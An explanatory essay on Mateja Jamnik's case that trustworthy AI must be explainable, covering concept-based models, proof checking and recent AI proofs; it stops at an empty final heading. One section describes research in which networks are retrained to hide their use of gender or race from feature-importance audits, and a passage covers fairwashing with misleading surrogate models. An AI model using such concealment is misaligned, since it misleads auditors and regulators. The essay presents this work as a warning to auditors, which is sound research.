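# Mateja Jamnik on why trustworthy AI must be explainable

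## Who Mateja Jamnik is and why she says trust needs explanation

Mateja Jamnik is a computer scientist of Slovenian and British nationality and Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Her research aims to make computers reason in ways people can follow. She argues that trust in AI depends on explanation, and also on systems solving problems intuitively, adapting to the person using them, and taking in what human experts already know. She has taught explainable AI at Cambridge. Much of that field deals with deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. These networks drive most current AI products, and people can rarely tell why one gave a particular answer.

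Mateja Jamnik's curriculum vitae lists a first degree in mathematics and computer studies from Trent University in Canada, a postgraduate diploma in computer science from Cambridge, and doctoral research at the University of Edinburgh from 1995 to 1998. Alan Bundy, a specialist in automated reasoning, supervised her doctorate. She then spent about three years as a research fellow in Birmingham, returned to Cambridge in 2002, and has held her chair since October 2019.

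Mateja Jamnik started in mathematics. As a student she liked intuitive proofs and began to wonder how to model that intuition on a machine, she told Starreveld (2025) in *Bringing mathematical intuition into AI models*. AI was out of fashion ("it was not cool to work on AI"), and Edinburgh, by her account, was the only university in the world with a department for it. For her doctorate she wrote a program that turned proofs by picture into formal proofs. She still wants AI systems "that work in more human-like ways", according to her research page, *Mateja Jamnik*, and she combines AI reasoning with machine learning partly to make predictions that can be explained to people. She applies the work to cancer medicine and tutoring. Her interest in explanation thus came from an interest in how people think, well before it was common to complain that neural networks are opaque.

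### Black boxes and explanations

Before defining any terms, Jamnik, Shams and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025) admit in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the vocabulary here is muddled. Their slides are for the first lecture of a Cambridge master's course. All three share credit for the definitions. Zohreh Shams was then lead researcher at the company Leap Labs, and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga was a doctoral student.

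A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. The standard example is the deep neural network. Anyone with the weights can write out the arithmetic behind a prediction, but it is so long and non-linear that nobody can tell which factors determined the answer. The lecturers contrast such a network with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions and yields rules that a reader can check and object to. In their tree for the passengers of the Titanic, for example, a male passenger under nine and a half with three or fewer family members had an 89% chance of surviving.

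They define an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. These two requirements are in tension. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly accurate, but a doctor couldn't use it. A simple account of the diagnosis may be easy to follow and still be false.

The University of Cambridge's course description for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists Jamnik as principal lecturer, gives two broad ways to get an explanation: constructing explanations for a network's predictions, or designing networks that are interpretable from the start. Post-hoc explanations are produced after training for a model that wasn't built to be understood, whereas a model that is interpretable by design is built so that people can follow the steps to its answer.

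The lecture's main example of a post-hoc method shows where the accuracy condition bites. An engineer first trains a black-box model on some data. She then trains a second, simple model, such as a decision tree, on the same inputs, but with the black box's predictions as the answers to learn. If the simple model (the "surrogate") matches the black box closely enough, she reads the surrogate as an account of the black box. The measure of the match is

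R² = 1 − Σ(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

where y*ᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for case i, ŷᵢ is the black box's prediction for the same case, and ȳ is the average of the black box's predictions. A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate that does no better than always guessing the average gives 0. Note what the score leaves open: it compares answers, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

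Another post-hoc method, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. For a model that scores credit card applications, the engineer sets every applicant's savings to the same figure, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of figures. The resulting curve shows how the average score changes with savings. Jamnik and colleagues point out that the method ignores interactions between inputs. Suppose savings raise the score of young applicants and lower it for old ones. The curve could then be flat, and an auditor would conclude that savings do not matter.

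### The talk and its four ingredients

Jamnik has made her general case in a talk, "How can we make trustworthy AI?", which she gave to several audiences in 2023 and 2024. The University of Cambridge's hour-long video, *How can we make trustworthy AI?* (2023), records the October 2023 talk but has no transcript. In writing, the argument is available only in the talk's one-paragraph abstracts and in what she has written and taught elsewhere.

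The abstracts begin with the claim that headlines used to be about fear of AI, but now that AI is everywhere, people have moved from asking whether to use it to asking how to make it trustworthy. For some uses, however, such as criminal sentencing, whether to use AI at all is still a fair question, and explaining the system better does not answer it.

She then lists what she considers essential for building trust, which in the conference version, *How Can We Make Trustworthy AI?* (Jamnik, 2023), is intuitiveness, interaction, explainability and the inclusion of human domain knowledge. By October, *How can we make trustworthy AI?* (Jamnik, 2023) had replaced "interaction" with "adaptability", and the 2024 abstract from CHIA, Cambridge's centre for human-inspired AI, keeps the change. The conference version opens by asking how we can trust the AI systems we use, while the later ones ask how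 we can make those systems trustworthy. The rewording may be only stylistic, but it shifts the question from people to machines.

None of the abstracts defines the four terms, so their meaning has to come from her other statements. Of the four, intuitiveness appears earliest in those statements. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence is growing up fast*, a feature from her time as an adviser to the House of Lords, she uses the example of finding the area of a parallelogram. A person might picture cutting off a corner and moving it across to make a rectangle, while a machine might integrate a function, which works but is "like using a sledgehammer to crack a nut". The feature reports that she believes machines will need human-like shortcuts of this kind to explain their workings to people.

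A machine could integrate the function and then show the user the picture with the moved corner. The user would understand the picture, but it would fail the accuracy condition because the machine didn't use it to get the answer. A machine that reasoned by moving the corner could meet both conditions. I think this is the best reading of why intuitiveness belongs in an argument about trust. But in the same feature, José Hernandez-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suggests that the most useful machines may be those that think in ways people cannot. If so, requiring machines to use human methods would sacrifice some of their usefulness.

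An adaptable system must suit the person as well as the problem. In a profile for a doctoral training centre, Jamnik describes building systems that recommend representations "appropriate for a human and a problem at hand". One pupil might get a diagram where another gets algebra. The older word, interaction, suggests something slightly different, a back-and-forth in which the user can press for more. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?* bases its account of trust on that kind of exchange. People trust one another without seeing inside each other's brains, by asking for reasons, testing the replies and trying out "what if" questions. The same article concedes that this works partly because people share a cognitive architecture and a history, so a person's stated reasons probably reflect something of the real ones. That inference is much less reliable with a machine, and conversation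 alone cannot make it reliable.

Explainability requires accounts that meet the two conditions above. Human domain knowledge, the last ingredient, requires a way for the system to take in what experts know, both while it learns and while it reasons. People should be able to understand the machine's solutions, and the machine should be able to use what people tell it. A radiologist who can see that a network is wrong but has no way to tell it can only discard the answer.

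### Mammograms and court software

The lecture gives cases to support the abstracts' claim that explanation matters. Jamnik and colleagues tell their students that with black-box models in high-stakes tasks, things "CAN and WILL go south".

Their first case is medical. Citing a 2021 article by Barnett and colleagues, they report that neural networks for reading mammograms focused mostly on healthy tissue rather than on the tumour. A test score can miss this failure, because if something in the surrounding tissue happens to go along with cancer in the available images, a network can score well by focusing there and then fail at a hospital where the pattern does not hold. Showing where the network focused reveals the possible problem, but a radiologist still has to judge whether it is one, since tissue outside a tumour can carry real information. The slide has no figures for how often the networks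 erred or whether any patient was harmed, so it supports a claim about hidden risk but not about injury.

The second case is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS was racially biased. The lecturers also cite a later rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, and tell students that ProPublica's analysis might have been mistaken. They do not need to settle who was right for their purpose, because outsiders have to argue about bias in a black box from its results.

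But the case is less clear-cut than the mammograms, because a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner refuses to show it. Vered and Miller (2018), in *What were you thinking?*, imagine an expert witness who tells a judge that the defendant is 90 per cent certain to reoffend, but withholds the reasoning as intellectual property. A disclosure rule would help that judge, but no advance in explainable AI would. Even after full disclosure, people would still have to argue over what counts as fair treatment, which examining the software cannot settle.

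The lecture also cites press reports on unsafe cancer advice from IBM's Watson, an arrest that followed a facial recognition match, Amazon's hiring tool, and predictive policing. These reports show that AI systems fail in ways that matter, but they don't show whether an explanation would have prevented each failure.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

People may trust a system that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does, because whether a system deserves trust depends on how it behaves, not on what its users believe. Jamnik's abstracts use "trust" for the goal and "trustworthy" for the systems. An explanation can increase users' trust without making the system more trustworthy, or the reverse.

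Jamnik and colleagues list seven things that explanation supports, and trust is not one of them. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third sorts the items by the distinction above.

| Reason | What the explanation is for | Which kind of trust it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Improving and debugging the model | Deserving trust |
| Fairness | Removing unwanted bias | Deserving trust |
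| Safety | Making safer decisions | Deserving trust |
| Privacy | Preserving privacy | Deserving trust, in principle |
| Usability | Letting people act on the answer | Mostly being trusted |
| Collaboration | Giving users better control and interaction | Both |
| Accountability | Documentation and governance | Deserving trust, indirectly |

Privacy is the odd entry because it can conflict with explanation. Some of the explanations in the same lecture show the user similar past cases, which in a hospital are the cases of other patients.

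A doctor deciding today whether to rely on the mammogram network should trust it less after hearing a good explanation. Slides for another Cambridge course (University of Cambridge, 2025) describe the goal as "calibrated" or "appropriate" trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is. An explanation that only ever reassures fails by that standard. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, and Jamnik has worked on the gap between looking trustworthy and being so. *You shouldn't trust me*, a joint paper by Dimanov, Jamnik and two colleagues listed in a talk hosted by Data Responsibly, is about models that learn to conceal things from the people inspecting them.

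Accountability concerns different people, such as the patient whose tumour the network missed or the defendant with a high risk score. They can't fix the model, but they need to know why the decision was made, and someone has to answer for it. European law now gives them some rights here. By Miller's (2019) standard, a person should be able to see why a decision was made and how different inputs would have changed it. An explanation can serve accountability without improving the model, though an organisation that expects questions has a motive to build a better model. In practice, the link between explanation and accountability is weak. The same Data Responsibly slides cite a 2020 study of companies that had deployed explainable machine learning, which found that the methods did not serve the companies' transparency goals. Methnani (2026) concludes in *Promises and Perils of Explainable Artificial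 Intelligence* that the choice of technique depends on who needs the explanation.

Of these reasons, correction bears most directly on whether a system deserves trust, and it requires the most from an explanation. A developer who learns that the network is relying on healthy tissue can retrain it if the explanation is accurate, but a plausible, inaccurate explanation would lead her to fix the wrong thing. The 2026–27 description of the University of Cambridge course *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* emphasises detecting and correcting bad behaviour before it does harm. Carl Henrik Ek now leads the course and Jamnik is not among the lecturers, so that emphasis is not evidence of her view.

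Even on Jamnik's account, explanation is not the only way to earn trust. People take medicines without being able to say how they work, because somebody has tested them. Jamnik told Starreveld that language models are unfit for safety-critical decisions, especially decisions about people, because they offer no guarantee of correctness, whereas rule-based systems can. In mathematics such a guarantee may be enough, since a program can check a proof that nobody finds illuminating. No program can check a diagnosis in this way, so doctors have to check it against their own knowledge. They can do that only if the model reasons in terms they recognise and lets them change those terms, which Jamnik's group tries to provide with its concept-based models.

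## Building networks that reason in human concepts

Post-hoc methods are the easiest way to explain a network. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020), which Jamnik co-wrote, showed that whoever controls the network can deliberately defeat many of these methods. That is a good reason to build models that need no separate explanation.

They studied feature importance methods, which score how much each input, such as income or gender, contributed to a decision. An auditor might check a loan model for discrimination by looking up the score for gender. To make that score fall, the researchers took networks that already worked and trained them further with an added penalty:

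L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

Here L is the network's usual error, n is the number of people in the training data, and xᵢⱼ is the value of sensitive feature j for person i. Each term in the sum is a slope that measures how much the error would change if person i's recorded gender changed slightly. The weight α, which they set to 3, controls how strongly training pushes those slopes towards zero.

A network can have a flat slope with respect to gender and still use it. The data record gender as one of two values, say 0 and 1, so the network's output can be flat around each value yet differ between them.

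The researchers tried this on ten pairings of a dataset with a sensitive feature, including gender in income data and race in the COMPAS records. In the income data, LIME, a popular importance method, placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before the extra training and about 29 after it. Five other methods showed the same kind of drop. The disguise also reduced accuracy on new cases by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the altered networks disagreed with the originals on 7% to 19% of cases. An auditor with both versions would notice these differences, but auditors normally get only one.

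The altered networks still seemed to be using the hidden feature, because they were more accurate than networks that received the same value of it for everyone. After the alteration, unfairness on six standard measures rose for some features and fell for others. Dimanov and colleagues also construct a model that ignores age but rejects the only deserving young applicant while accepting every deserving older one. So an importance score near zero is weak evidence of fairness even when nobody has tampered with it.

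Surrogates, the simple stand-in models from the Cambridge lecture, have the same problem. The owner of a black box can look for a surrogate that matches it closely but makes it seem fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing. According to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), the deception carries over to new cases and other black boxes, so it will be hard to detect in practice. A regulator therefore cannot rely on an explanation from a developer with something to hide, though none of this shows that an honest developer's explanation is wrong.

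### From concepts to an answer

A concept bottleneck model is interpretable by design. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Jamnik's group has since worked on its weaknesses. A concept predictor turns the input, such as a scan, into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list. A label predictor, usually a simple weighted sum, then turns those numbers into an answer. The label predictor never receives the scan itself, so it can use only the concept numbers.

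Training such a model requires examples labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answer. In CUB, a collection of bird pictures that most of this research uses, the answer is one of 200 species and the concepts are 112 features such as wing colour and beak type. Someone has to supply all these labels, and in medicine that requires an expensive specialist.

Take an invented model for breast scans with two concepts, a for "irregular edge" and b for "uneven density". Its label predictor is

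risk = σ(3a + 2b − 2.5)

where σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. For one patient the concept predictor gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The score is 0.6 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.9, and the risk comes out at about 29%. A doctor looks at the scan, sees that the edge is plainly irregular, and changes a to 1. The score rises to 1.5 and the risk to about 82%. This is a concept intervention. The doctor can also ask "what if" questions in the same way: if the density turned out to be even (b = 0), the risk would be about 62%.

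The formula that explains the answer also produced it, so the explanation of this half of the model must accurately describe how it works. The other half is still a deep network, so the doctor can see that the model gave the edge a value of 0.2, but not why.

### Concept embeddings

The label predictor can use only the listed concepts, so it has to do without any important sign that nobody listed. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained a concept bottleneck model on the bird pictures with a random quarter of the concepts. The model identified the right species 56% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary network.

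Jamnik's group had already proposed a way round this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number for each concept with two lists of numbers, or vectors. One of them, c⁺, stands for the concept being present ("on") and the other, c⁻, for its being absent ("off"). The network computes both afresh for every image, estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

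p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

With p = 0.1, the mixture is mostly the "off" vector. If an expert says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives c⁺ alone. During training, the software makes such corrections itself, with a probability of 25% for each concept, so the network learns to respond to them.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each kind of network labelled correctly in the 2025 comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

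| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all 112 concepts | 71.2 | 71.0 | 76.7 |
| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 71.4 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Animals, all 85 concepts | 89.2 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 89.3 | 76.3 | 90.1 |
| Everyday images, 143 machine-labelled concepts | 80.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 25.4 | 24.2 | 34.9 |

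The concept embedding model improves most on the concept bottleneck model where the list of concepts has gaps. (The face scores are low for every model because there are 256 possible answers.) More surprisingly, it keeps up with the ordinary network on every test and usually beats it, so using concepts did not reduce accuracy on these tests.

The vectors made the model somewhat less clear, because nobody can read them. In the invented scan model, the irregular edge's whole contribution was 3a, whereas each concept in the concept embedding models for birds and faces contributes sixteen unnamed numbers. The doctor would still see the probability p, but two scans with identical concept probabilities can get different diagnoses.

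Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued in 2022 that the vectors are no less interpretable than single numbers. They grouped images by their vectors for a concept and checked whether the images in each group were alike in having or lacking that concept. By this score the vectors did about as well as single numbers, and sometimes better. But the score mainly measures how well the vectors separate white wings from other wings, and it drops little if they also hold other information. The researchers' own plots show that the vectors for "has white wings" also sorted the birds by species.

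In another experiment, they simulated an expert who makes mistakes when correcting concepts, and found that a few mistakes did little harm to accuracy. They consider this robustness and suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the answer. But this might concern a doctor, because if the answer stays the same when the concepts are wrong, it doesn't depend on the concepts alone.

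### What the concepts contain

The name of a concept is only a label that the designers gave to an output of the network. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga, Jamnik and colleagues checked whether networks predict each concept from the right part of the image. They blacked out parts of bird pictures. Covering the part that a concept describes changed a standard model's estimate by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. With the tail hidden, the model still predicted the tail's colour, which it must have inferred from the rest of the bird. Covering parts of the image had even less effect on concept embedding models, for which the two figures were 0.035 and 0.034.

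Such guesses are often right, since a bird's colours tend to go together, but they fail on birds with unusual combinations. The mammogram networks that focused on healthy tissue had a similar fault. A concept model could also rely on healthy tissue when it reports an "irregular edge", and a doctor reading that label would have no reason to suspect it.

Raman and colleagues also made artificial pictures in which each position holds a square or a triangle, and the shape at one position gives no clue to the others, so pixels elsewhere in the picture don't help identify it. Every network reached perfect accuracy. Yet the researchers could shift the estimate for a shape by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers, by altering only pixels elsewhere in the picture. These were worst-case alterations that no camera would produce. Stopping the training early, penalising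 large weights and training on altered pictures did not fix the problem without reducing accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts did help against milder, more natural changes.

Leakage is a different fault, in which a concept's value also carries information about something else. Suppose that the invented scan model learns to report a = 0.23 instead of 0.20 whenever the scan comes from a hospital with sicker patients. Its predictions improve and the value still means "probably absent", but a now carries information about the hospital. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. When Debole and colleagues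 tested models that learn concepts from another AI system's labels, they found no strong link between a model's accuracy and the quality of its concepts.

Concept embedding models leak by design, because their vectors are meant to carry information that the list of concepts leaves out. Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Debole and colleagues treat leakage as a threat to interpretability but concede that it may not always be worth avoiding, and Espinosa Zarlenga published a position paper defending it in 2026.

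On unfamiliar images, however, leakage can spoil the corrections, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. In the 2025 experiments, they added random specks to the test images and then corrected more and more of the concepts. Once they had corrected all of them, a concept bottleneck model did as well on the noisy images as on clean ones, because its label predictor received only the corrected numbers. A concept embedding model did significantly worse on the noisy images, because the network still computes c⁺ from the noisy image even after the expert replaces p. This is a serious weakness in a medical tool, since a doctor's corrections should help most when the scan is poor.

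Their remedy is a model called MixCEM, which splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c = c̄ + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

The fixed part c̄ is the same for every image, while r(x) carries the extra information from image x. H(p) measures the network's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 when there is none to 1 when p = 0.5. The model keeps about 92% of the extra information at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. The researchers had noticed that networks' concept predictions were less certain for noisy images, so the leak should stop when it is most likely to do harm. They also train the model to perform well using the fixed parts alone.

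On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was never much more than two percentage points below that of a concept embedding model. On noisy animal pictures, with corrections and a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy was up to about 48% higher. Its advantage without corrections was modest. On the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, adding specks to 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from about 75% to 30%, while a concept embedding model's accuracy fell to 24%.

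The remedy works only if the network has low confidence when it should. If it has high confidence about a strange image, it will let the extra information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that an expert can't correct the network when the image is so poor that the expert can't recognise the concept either.

### Whether people decide better

The "expert" in all these experiments is a program that looks up the right concept in the dataset. The 2022 paper measures "user trust" by a model's accuracy after such corrections, without asking any users. Real people may overlook a wrong concept or not bother to change it.

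Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people recruited online. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Sorting emails was a familiar task with fuzzy concepts, such as "time pressure", while sorting sparrows was unfamiliar but used concepts that anyone can check, such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, picked so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. In both tasks, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to see the model's answer, to see the answer with its six concepts, or to see both and be able to change the concepts.

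| Support | Emails, % correct | Sparrows, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83 | 83 |

On the emails, people did better with any kind of help from the model than with none, but the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. On the sparrows, only people who saw the concepts did significantly better than those without help, and their advantage over people who saw only the model's answer could have been due to chance. The model alone would have scored 80%, slightly less than the people who saw the concepts.

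About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest mostly used the feature as its designers intended, but participants overall changed only 33% of the wrong concepts in the sparrow task and 22% in the email task. When the researchers excluded the people who never intervened, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the bare answer. The remaining people may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email task.

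These participants were members of the public, and a specialist reading a scan may behave differently. A 2025 study by Furby and colleagues recruited people with expertise in dermatology. But as Bogani and colleagues point out, it had no group that worked unaided and none that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

After the task, participants rated their trust in the model. Those who saw its concepts did not trust it significantly more than those who saw only its answer, whether or not they could change the concepts. Participants who did change concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a human novice. These results fit poorly with the idea that explanation earns trust, if that means people report more trust, but they fit better with the aim of trust that matches the model's reliability. The model was wrong on one item in five,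 so people who had corrected its concepts had good reason to rate it lower.

Seeing the model's concepts did give people some protection against its mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, 68% of the answers from people who could see its concepts were right, against 55% from people who saw only its verdict. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it did not appear among people who could also change the concepts. On this evidence, a hospital has little reason to pay for concept labels to make doctors trust a model more, but somewhat better reason to pay for them to help doctors catch its errors, provided that the concepts are easy to check and the doctors check them.

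## Combining neural networks with rule-based reasoning

A doctor checking a model's concepts will miss some mistakes, but in mathematics a program can check every step. Jamnik wants to give AI more of that kind of security. Language models "can do a lot of informal mathematics", she told Starreveld in December 2025, but nothing guarantees that their arguments are right, so she considers the models unfit for safety-critical decisions.

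A language model can't guarantee that its reasoning is correct, because it learns by predicting the next word of a text, and very likely next words can form a false step in a proof. A rule-based program takes only the steps its rules allow, so if the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, neither does the program. But somebody has to write the rules, and they don't improve with experience. Jamnik's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbolic (rule-based) programs. The network can then generate steps that may be wrong, because the symbolic program rejects any that its rules don't allow.

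### DIAMOND

Jamnik was already combining guesses with checks in the 1990s, without a neural network. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose claimed in a 1995 lecture in Edinburgh that no machine could automate proofs by diagram. Jamnik, Bundy and Green (1999) took this as a challenge in *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments* and answered it with DIAMOND, the program Jamnik wrote for her doctorate.

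Take a square of four rows of four dots. Cut off the top row and the right-hand column together, as an L-shape. It has 7 dots: four in the row and four in the column, less the corner dot that they share. A three-by-three square remains, and further cuts remove L-shapes of 5, 3 and 1 dots. So 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. An L-shape cut from a square of side n has 2n − 1 dots, which suggests that

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

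The drawing proves this only for n = 4, and nobody can draw a square of unspecified side n, so DIAMOND starts from particular cases. The user proves two of them, say for sides 3 and 4, by choosing each cut from a menu of operations. In the full version, the user also shows that every L-shape has an odd number of dots by removing pairs of dots from its two ends until one dot is left. This takes three removals for the largest L-shape in the side-4 square and two for the largest in the side-3 square.

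The program then looks for what the larger proof adds to the smaller one. It assumes that the number of removals has the form an + b, where n is the side of the square, and solves

4a + b = 3 and 3a + b = 2

This gives a = 1 and b = −1, so an L-shape of side n takes n − 1 removals. (The number of removals that belong to the second L-shape isn't given in advance, so DIAMOND tries every possible number and discards those that don't fit the rest of the proof.) The resulting general recipe is to cut off one L-shape, remove n − 1 pairs of dots from it, and repeat with the smaller square until no dots are left.

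The recipe is still a guess, since a pattern that fits two cases can fail on the next. DIAMOND checks it by induction. A square of side 0 has no dots, so there is nothing to cut. Suppose the recipe correctly splits a square of side n into L-shapes of sides 1 to n. One cut turns a square of side n + 1 into an L-shape of side n + 1 and a square of side n, which the recipe already splits correctly. The recipe therefore works for every n, and since cutting never changes the number of dots, the formula is true.

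The program does this last check on symbolic descriptions of the diagrams, because it can't draw the general case either. The guarantee therefore comes from formal logic rather than from the picture, which provides the insight. But the logic and the picture concern the same cuts, so the picture is an accurate account of the proof. If a machine found an area by integration and then showed the user a picture, the picture would not be an account of its proof. From the start, Jamnik and colleagues wanted both to guarantee that the proof had no mistakes and "to gain an insight into the proof".

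The researchers tested DIAMOND on 26 theorems besides the three they had used to develop it. All were about whole numbers, and DIAMOND could not prove Pythagoras' theorem. The user had to supply the idea of each proof, and a program that could discover such proofs remained a long-term goal. Jamnik told Starreveld that the work dispelled a long-held assumption that diagrams can't be formal. Others share the credit, since the 1999 paper cites earlier work that treated Venn diagrams as a formal system. DIAMOND was new in that every step of a proof led from one diagram to another, with no algebra in between.

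### Learning from harder and harder conjectures

The system Jamnik described in 2025 is meant to find the ideas as well. A conjecturer proposes statements that may be true, a prover looks for proofs, and a proof checker verifies every step. The researchers first choose target theorems that the prover can't yet prove. The conjecturer begins with simple statements that serve only as practice. As an invented example, if the target were the formula for the sum of the first n cubes, an early conjecture might be the formula above for odd numbers. The prover trains on the proofs it finds, and the researchers measure which conjectures helped it most with the targets. Those become models for similar but slightly harder conjectures.

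The checker makes this training possible by rejecting bad proofs without a mathematician having to read them. A prover may produce thousands of bad proofs for each good one. The conjectures must also be of the right difficulty, because the prover learns nothing from those it can already prove easily and has no proof to learn from when they are far beyond it.

Jamnik told Starreveld that the bottleneck was a lack of theorems with proofs in formal language. A month earlier, in the abstract for a Cambridge talk, *AI for Math*, Jamnik (2025) had blamed a shortage of good conjectures. The two problems are closely related, because a prover and a checker can supply proofs once they have suitable statements.

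She also wants a mathematician to judge which conjectures are interesting, though she described this as a future step. A checker can't judge this, because a statement can be true and provable but pointless. In the talk she argued for "centring the human" and for building an "AI-human mathematician" that would change how people explore mathematics. Neither the interview nor the abstract includes results for the system, so they are better evidence of her aims than of how well it works.

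### Autoformalisation

Centuries of books and papers contain far more mathematics than any formal library, but a proof checker can't read them. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Jamnik told Starreveld that her group pioneered it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that others had already trained networks for this purpose. Jamnik was one of the paper's seven authors, several of them at Google. Their new finding was that general-purpose language models could do the translation without special training.

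The researchers used two language models, PaLM and Codex, and the proof checker Isabelle. They showed a model a few math problems alongside their Isabelle translations, then gave it a new problem to translate. In one new problem, girls at a school line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. PaLM correctly turned this into a statement to prove: if n mod 8 = 7, then n mod 4 = 3, where n is the number of girls and "mod" gives the remainder after division.

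The researchers then read Codex's translations of 150 competition problems and found 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common fault, in 46 translations, was a failure to match an ordinary term to its formal definition. For example, Codex wrote "linear f" for a linear function, as if Isabelle already had that term.

In a second experiment, a prover attempted the translated statements and trained on the proofs that passed the check. Its success rate on MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. The training helped even though most of the sampled translations had faults, because a mistranslated statement can still be true, and its proof is still useful for training.

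Mistranslation matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the original statement is true. If PaLM had written that three girls, instead of seven, were left over from the rows of eight, Isabelle could still have verified the result, because three girls are left over from rows of four in both cases. The proof would be valid, but for a different problem from the original.

### The proofs of 2026

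The success rates of 2022 are now out of date. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the mathematics behind physicists' account of the strong nuclear force is well defined. The committee withheld the material while it checked the proof, and had released all of it by 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, for such a problem, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

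OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In early November, Douglas and colleagues had been comparing the definitions in Lean, the proof checker OpenAI used, with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Many translations in 2022 failed because the formal statement didn't match its intended meaning, and the same problem arose in this advanced physics proof.

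In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if one can be deformed continuously into the other, and they match smoothly if the deformation also makes no creases. The conjecture was that every four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere also matches the sphere smoothly, and the model found one that doesn't. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of this counterexample, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

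OpenAI gave two arguments for the result, and only one came with a Lean proof. The other uses "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison had developed with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but joked that without a Lean proof the second argument might be "nonsense", and invited readers to have their own AIs write one.

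All this supports Jamnik's view that a powerful network needs a checker. The models of 2026 are much better at mathematics than those of 2022, yet experts still want a proof checked in Lean before they believe it. The evidence for her particular training scheme is weaker. Developers train models on automatically checked proofs, including proofs of computer-generated problems, but that doesn't show that they choose conjectures as she proposes.

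There is less support for the idea that machines need to reason as people do. Yang-Hui He, who has written a textbook on AI in mathematics, told a panel covered by Physics World that AI is doing mathematics well "without any understanding of mathematics". At the same event, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora attributed its success to its being "basically tireless". These are experts' impressions rather than findings, and a model that has learned from human proofs may well have picked up some human methods. Still, nobody had to build human-like intuition into these systems by hand, the way Jamnik did with DIAMOND.

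These results did need human knowledge. One of the Poincaré arguments relies on Morrison's lasagna modules, and the Yang–Mills construction rests on earlier work that the committee found OpenAI had not properly credited. Some results also involved people more directly, which is closer to the partnership Jamnik hopes for. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

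### A guarantee is not an explanation

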